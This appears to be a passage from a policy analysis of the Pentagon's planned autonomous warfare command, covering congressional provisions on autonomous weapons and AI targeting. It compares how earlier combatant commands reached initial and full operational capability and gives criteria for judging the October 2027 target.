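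The drone that hunts rocket launchers might not meet the requirement that a weapon can be stopped, because its operator has no working radio link. The Pentagon might argue that a built-in time limit is a method of termination, but a court or committee might disagree, so the negotiators should say in the text whether it counts. The record-keeping rule has a similar problem, since a drone that explodes on impact destroys its records unless it transmits them first.

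The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems and another creating a programme for reporting AI incidents. But the bill would also require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That provision addresses the gap that Maven exposed. Together with the Senate's list of features, it would cover both the software that proposes a target and the weapon that attacks it.

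If negotiators drop both versions, Hegseth and later secretaries can rewrite Directive 3000.09 as they like within existing law. If negotiators keep the Senate's version, the Pentagon will need another act of Congress, not just a new directive, to abolish the senior review.

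## Reaching initial capability by October 2027

The new commander will probably be the person who declares initial operational capability (IOC), and will have more at stake in that decision than almost anyone. The chapter of federal law on combatant commands doesn't mention IOC, so no statute sets out what a new command must be able to do before the declaration or who must check. In practice the commander announces IOC, normally with the defense secretary's agreement.

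The Pentagon borrowed the term "initial operational capability" (IOC) from weapons buying, where it has a fairly strict meaning. A new helicopter reaches IOC when the first units have received it and can fly and maintain it. The service decides beforehand how many aircraft, crews and spare parts that takes. Full operational capability (FOC) comes when all the planned units have what they need. A headquarters consists mostly of people who plan and give orders, and deciding how many of them make up an initial capability is much harder than counting helicopters.

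### How Space Command declared itself ready

The most recent case shows that a commander has considerable freedom to decide when a command has reached IOC. According to U.S. Space Command's *Organization and Subordinate Commands*, the command itself would finalise the criteria for both IOC and FOC. Its commander, General James Dickinson, then declared IOC at a conference in Colorado Springs on 24 August 2021.

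By then Space Command had struggled to meet the strict definition of IOC in the military's joint documents, according to Air Force Times. Dickinson said that this definition made sense for weapons but not for a combatant command. He saw the milestone as more about being able to produce effects now than about fielding a weapon "or even reaching a specific set of criteria". The achievements he listed included two subordinate organisations, a working command-and-control system and several war games.

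Dickinson was right that a rule written for helicopters fits a headquarters badly, but his alternative gave outsiders nothing to check. He also said that the command had been "absolutely ready since day one", the Department of War reported, and day one was almost two years before the declaration. If so, the declaration changed the command's status more than its abilities.

According to SpaceNews, IOC meant that the command now had enough people and resources to protect American satellites and deter attacks. Yet in June, two months before the declaration, Dickinson had written to lawmakers that the command lacked "the necessary fiscal support" to make up earlier shortfalls. He asked for another $26.8 million to help it reach full capability. Both statements could be true, since an organisation can do its first tasks while short of money for the rest, but outsiders could not have known which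 tasks the command was ready to do.

The standard for FOC was nearly as loose. Dickinson declared FOC in December 2023 after an internal evaluation against five criteria, listed in Intelligence Community News' *USSPACECOM reaches full operational capability*. The command had to carry out its assigned mission while running exercises and responding to crises, have the right skills, infrastructure and internal processes, and be able to set requirements for future wars. These criteria are sensible, but a sympathetic evaluator could find that almost any working headquarters met them.

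In *U.S. Space Command* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, officials described continuing problems with personnel, facilities and communications even after the command had declared itself fully capable. They said its arrangements were not sustainable in the long term.

AutoWarCom's commander will be under more pressure than Dickinson was, because Hegseth has publicly promised a date. A commander who takes over in the summer and misses that date would start the job by publicly failing to meet a deadline someone else set. West and Strasiser could make the declaration of initial capability more credible by publishing the criteria in the spring, before anyone knows whether the command will meet them, and by asking the Joint Staff or the Pentagon's inspector general to check the result.

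### The timetables of four earlier commands

The table gives the main dates for four commands and for AutoWarCom. "Decision" means the law, order or announcement that started the work.

| Command | Decision | Legal establishment | Initial capability | Full capability | Months from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command | 14 November 1986 | 16 April 1987 | Unclear | Unclear | 5 to activation, 59 to full control of its budget |
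| Africa Command | 6 February 2007 | 1 October 2008 | 1 October 2007 | 1 October 2008 | 8 to initial, 20 to full |
| Cyber Command | 23 June 2009 | 21 May 2010 under Strategic Command, 4 May 2018 as a combatant command | 21 May 2010 | 31 October 2010 | 11 to initial, 16 to full, 106 to combatant command |
| Space Command | 18 December 2018 | 29 August 2019 | 24 August 2021 | December 2023 | 32 to initial, 60 to full |
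| AutoWarCom | 30 September 2026 | No date published | 1 October 2027 (target) | No date published | 12 to initial |

Hegseth allowed 366 days between his announcement and initial operational capability, and 305 remained when the November memo came out. The target looks ordinary compared with Africa Command, which took 237 days, and Cyber Command, which took 332, but Space Command took 980.

Africa Command and Cyber Command, the two fast commands, reached IOC as subordinates of European Command and Strategic Command. AutoWarCom is not due to have a parent headquarters. A parent can supply lawyers, intelligence, secure networks and a commander with legal authority over the forces, and it continues the mission while the new staff learns it. Space Command started directly as a combatant command and took almost three times as long as Cyber Command, although the comparison is uncertain because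 its commander had a loose idea of IOC.

Hegseth gave up this advantage when he dropped his April plan for a subordinate command. He could still return to that plan for a year, for instance by opening AutoWarCom under Special Operations Command in October 2027 and separating it later. This would not necessarily look like a retreat, since Inside Government Contracts described even a subordinate command as the military's way of signalling that a mission is permanent. But the new commander would answer to another four-star officer, and Cyber Command's case shows that a temporary arrangement of this kind can last a long time.

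### Staff, confirmation and location

Africa Command reached initial capability quickly because European Command had been running most American military activity in Africa for years. The new command took over that work and some of the staff, and its first commander, General William Ward, had been European Command's deputy. Few African governments wanted to host the headquarters, so it opened in borrowed buildings in Stuttgart, Germany, and is still in that city. Africa Command had limited responsibilities when it declared initial capability, because European Command kept much of the work for another year.

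Cyber Command combined two existing organisations for attacking and defending networks, and shared a campus and a director with the National Security Agency. Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, ordered it to reach initial operating capability by October 2009. It did so seven months late, mainly because the Senate did not confirm its commander, Keith Alexander, until two weeks earlier, in May 2010.

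Cyber Command then declared full capability in October 2010, before the Pentagon decided to create most of the teams that now do its work. The 133 teams of its Cyber Mission Force reached full capability in May 2018. The command did not get direct control over most of the money for those teams until 2024, nearly 14 years after it opened. *The Other Quiet Professionals*, a RAND study of what cyber forces could learn from special forces, found that the young command had difficulty buying equipment, recruiting people and giving them careers, three tasks that are also on Project Agincourt's list.

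Space Command inherited forces and missions from Strategic Command, so Dickinson could call it ready from the first day. Its slowest task was choosing a headquarters site. The Air Force picked six candidates in 2019, then reopened the search to communities across the country in 2020 and received 66 nominations. In January 2021 it chose Huntsville, Alabama, over the provisional site in Colorado Springs, and two sets of auditors then found faults in the process, according to GAO. President Joe Biden chose Colorado Springs in July 2023, and Trump reversed that decision in September 2025.

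The Air Force had believed that the command could not reach full capability without a new permanent building. In April 2023 its commander, Dickinson, told the Air Force secretary that it would reach it by August in its existing offices, one to two years early. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US SPACECOM Achieves Full Operational Capability* pointed out, Colorado's lawmakers could now argue against moving the command on the grounds that a move would make it less ready.

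The Pentagon has not announced a site for AutoWarCom, and members of Congress from several states will want it. The Space Command case suggests using existing offices on a base that already has secure networks and choosing the permanent site later. Project Agincourt should say publicly that the first site is provisional, but shouldn't assume it will stay provisional. An analysis for the Air Force found that Huntsville would cost $426 million less than Colorado Springs over 15 years, so a hurried choice of location can cost more than running the headquarters for its first year.

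### How Congress forced the creation of Special Operations Command

Special Operations Command, the closest precedent for the command Hegseth wants, opened within five months of the law that required it. It needed another four and a half years to get full control of its budget.

In *Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict Legislation*, a study for the Army War College, Army colonel William Boykin (1991) wrote that the services cut funding for special operations by 95% during the 1970s. Boykin had served in Delta Force, a counterterrorism unit. The Air Force planned to retire its special operations gunships or hand them to the reserves, and its crews generally thought flying such missions would not help their careers. The Army created Delta Force in 1977, after German commandos had freed hostages from a hijacked airliner in Somalia and President Jimmy Carter asked whether American forces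 could do the same.

In April 1980 Carter sent a force to rescue 53 Americans held in Iran. Air Force transport planes flew Delta Force soldiers to a desert landing site, where they met Navy helicopters flown mostly by Marines. Too few helicopters arrived in working order, so the ground commander recommended calling off the mission. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, killing eight servicemen. According to *USSOCOM and SOF* (2021), investigators blamed the weather but also criticised the planning, the pilots' training and rehearsals, the command structure and the services' ability to work together.

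A panel under Admiral James Holloway recommended a permanent joint counterterrorism task force and an advisory panel of senior officers. The Pentagon created both that autumn. General Edward Meyer, the head of the Army, went further and proposed a unified command for unconventional warfare, but by most accounts the Air Force and Navy blocked it. Meyer then put the Army's own special forces under a single headquarters in 1982. The Army's conversion of a headquarters into FASCOM this October resembles that 1982 reorganisation, which did little to make the other services cooperate.

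Congress became impatient in 1986. That spring, supporters of reform were still considering a resolution that would only state Congress's opinion. In October, Congress gave the Pentagon a year to review whether it needed a special operations command. Less than a month later, before the review could make much progress, a law sponsored by Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn required the Pentagon to create one. Boykin calls this the first time that Congress had ordered the creation of a unified combatant command. His study gives less room to the services' side because it draws on interviews with people who helped to pass the law, and because he had himself taken part in the failed rescue.

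The services objected that Congress was creating "a whole new service", Cohen later told Defense Media Network. He replied that he only wanted to bring their existing special forces together. To get the law passed, he and Nunn let the Marine Corps keep its reconnaissance units out of the command, and the Marines did not join until 2006. The Pentagon wanted a two- or three-star commander, but the senators insisted on four stars, partly so the command could compete for money, according to SOFREP's *SOF History*.

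The Pentagon activated U.S. Special Operations Command in Tampa, Florida, on 16 April 1987. It could do so quickly because it was closing another headquarters there, Readiness Command, and the new command took over its buildings, much of its staff and its commander, General James Lindsay. By the command's own account, Lindsay resisted pressure to move to Washington because he did not want it "to become another staff agency". AutoWarCom risks becoming one too, because its start-up team works out of the Pentagon and its first tasks are mostly writing memos.

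U.S. Special Operations Command received its forces slowly after it opened in 1987. The Navy set up its component on the first day but argued for months that it should keep control of its SEAL teams, until the defense secretary ruled against it in October 1987. The Army's component followed in December 1989 and the Air Force's in May 1990. Hegseth wants every service to set up a component for AutoWarCom, but so far only the Army's has a name.

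Paul, Porche and Axelband (2014) found that many Pentagon opponents of U.S. Special Operations Command accepted the law creating it once it had passed, and even supported the command, while others kept delaying. "Bureaucracy includes an extensive bag of tricks," they wrote in *The Transition to and Evolution of U.S. Special Operations Command*, a chapter of the RAND study. For instance, the Pentagon went so long without a confirmed assistant secretary for special operations, a new post, that Congress ordered the Army secretary to do the job in the meantime.

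Control of the budget took longest to secure. Congress passed two more laws, in 1987 and 1988, to strengthen the commander's position. In January 1989 the deputy defense secretary, William Taft, signed a memo giving the commander authority over the special operations budget. The command took over some of the programmes in October 1990 and all of them in October 1991. By then its troops had already fought in Panama and the Gulf War with budgets that the services had largely drawn up.

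A headquarters can therefore send people into combat long before it controls its own budget. Early control matters more for AutoWarCom, because its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain equipment. If it has to wait four years for that control, the drones it was supposed to buy quickly will be several generations out of date.

### Whether drones are the new special forces

Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine Corps general, was a senior aide to Nunn on the Senate Armed Services Committee when Congress passed the 1986 law. In *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command*, Punaro (2026) argues that the technology has changed since then but "the underlying question is much the same", namely what the department should do when a capability becomes central to how America fights. He knows the history well, but because he helped to create one command, he might be expected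 to support creating another.

The comparison is strongest on careers and budgets. Air Force crews who avoided special operations in the 1970s worried, as drone pilots later did, that the assignment would keep them from being promoted. In both cases, the older branches also controlled the money.

The comparison with special forces is weaker on neglect, because they had lost nearly all their funding before Congress stepped in, while the Pentagon's requests for drone money have risen sharply. The source of resistance also differs, since Congress forced the 1986 command on an unwilling Pentagon, whereas the Pentagon wants this one and Congress has yet to agree.

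The two problems are also different. The rescue attempt in Iran failed partly because Army soldiers, Marine pilots and Air Force crews who had rarely trained together had to carry out a complicated plan in the dark. A joint command addressed that directly by training them together. The complaint about drones is that the military buys too few, pays too much and changes them too slowly, which a joint training headquarters would not obviously fix. West's buying office, DRPM-UxS, already exists and comes closer to addressing those problems.

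Special forces are also small, making up about 3% of the joint force according to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021). At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin put Special Operations Command at 72,000 people. One commander can plausibly select, train and equip that many people, but not everyone in the military who will fly a drone.

Evangelista, West's head of procurement, is among those looking to special operators for advice on buying, as *Lessons for Pentagon Procurement from the Special Operations Enterprise* (Evangelista, Teeter and Panter, 2026) explains. Order size affects how far the Pentagon can copy their methods. A buyer who knows the users and orders 50 radios can change the design after a phone call, but one who has ordered 50,000 has to consider factory tooling, spare parts and everyone who has already learned to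 use the old version.

Special operators are still probably the best early source of experienced people. In April, Special Operations Command was the only joint organisation supplying forces to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to testimony published by Small Wars Journal. AutoWarCom would have to borrow or take those people from a four-star commander who values them.

Punaro's comparison is therefore a good argument for giving drones a senior advocate and some protected money, but a weaker one for creating a separate force. It also suggests Hegseth could face long resistance, since the services held out for years against the 1986 law even though it was unusually detailed and had determined sponsors in the Senate. AutoWarCom may have to start with only a few signed delegations of authority.

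### How to judge the claim in October 2027

An outsider can test a declaration of IOC without seeing the Pentagon's criteria. The table sets out six things to look for.

| Item | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | A four-star officer whom the Senate has confirmed and who has taken over | An acting head, or a nominee waiting for a vote |
| Staff and site | Most of the posts planned for the first year filled, in secure offices the command can keep | Project Agincourt's team with a new sign on the door |
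| Assigned forces | Named units from at least two military departments, under the commander's orders | Component commands that are only staffs |
| Budget | A line for the command in the fiscal 2028 budget, and money it can already spend | A promise of transfers from other offices |
| Authorities | Signed documents stating what the commander may buy, approve and order | A statement that the authorities are being worked on |
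| Exercise or operation | A named event that the command ran, with dates, units and results | A demonstration staged by manufacturers |

The first and fourth items are easy to check because Senate votes and most budget documents are public. The Pentagon also publishes many of its directives. Unit assignments may stay secret, but battalions usually hold a ceremony when they change commands, and the local newspaper often covers it.

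The exercise is the hardest item to fake if the command publishes the results. In a good test, an infantry battalion would report that its drones lose their video two kilometres out, and the command would have 30 days to get a working fix to every company. It would then publish how many days the fix took, how many drones got through the jamming and what each hit cost. This would test the parts of the mission statement about adapting quickly and about the cost exchange. A regional commander could judge whether the result was useful, since that judgment would be more convincing than the new command's own.

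Missing one or two items is normal for a new headquarters, and earlier commands would not have passed on every count. Space Command in 2021 had a confirmed commander, forces and several exercises, but its site was provisional and its headquarters was not fully staffed. Africa Command in 2007 had a commander, borrowed offices and little else. Special Operations Command in its first summer did not control its budget and was still arguing with the Navy about the SEALs, but it later became one of the most powerful commands in the military.

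Assigned forces, signed authorities and a completed exercise should count most toward initial capability, because Project Agincourt already has leaders, a staff and a place to work. If the Pentagon adds only a confirmed commander and a larger office, it will have upgraded the start-up team without creating a command that can do part of its mission. In that case, the commander would do better to announce a delay and explain why. Few people remember that Cyber Command missed its first deadline by seven months.
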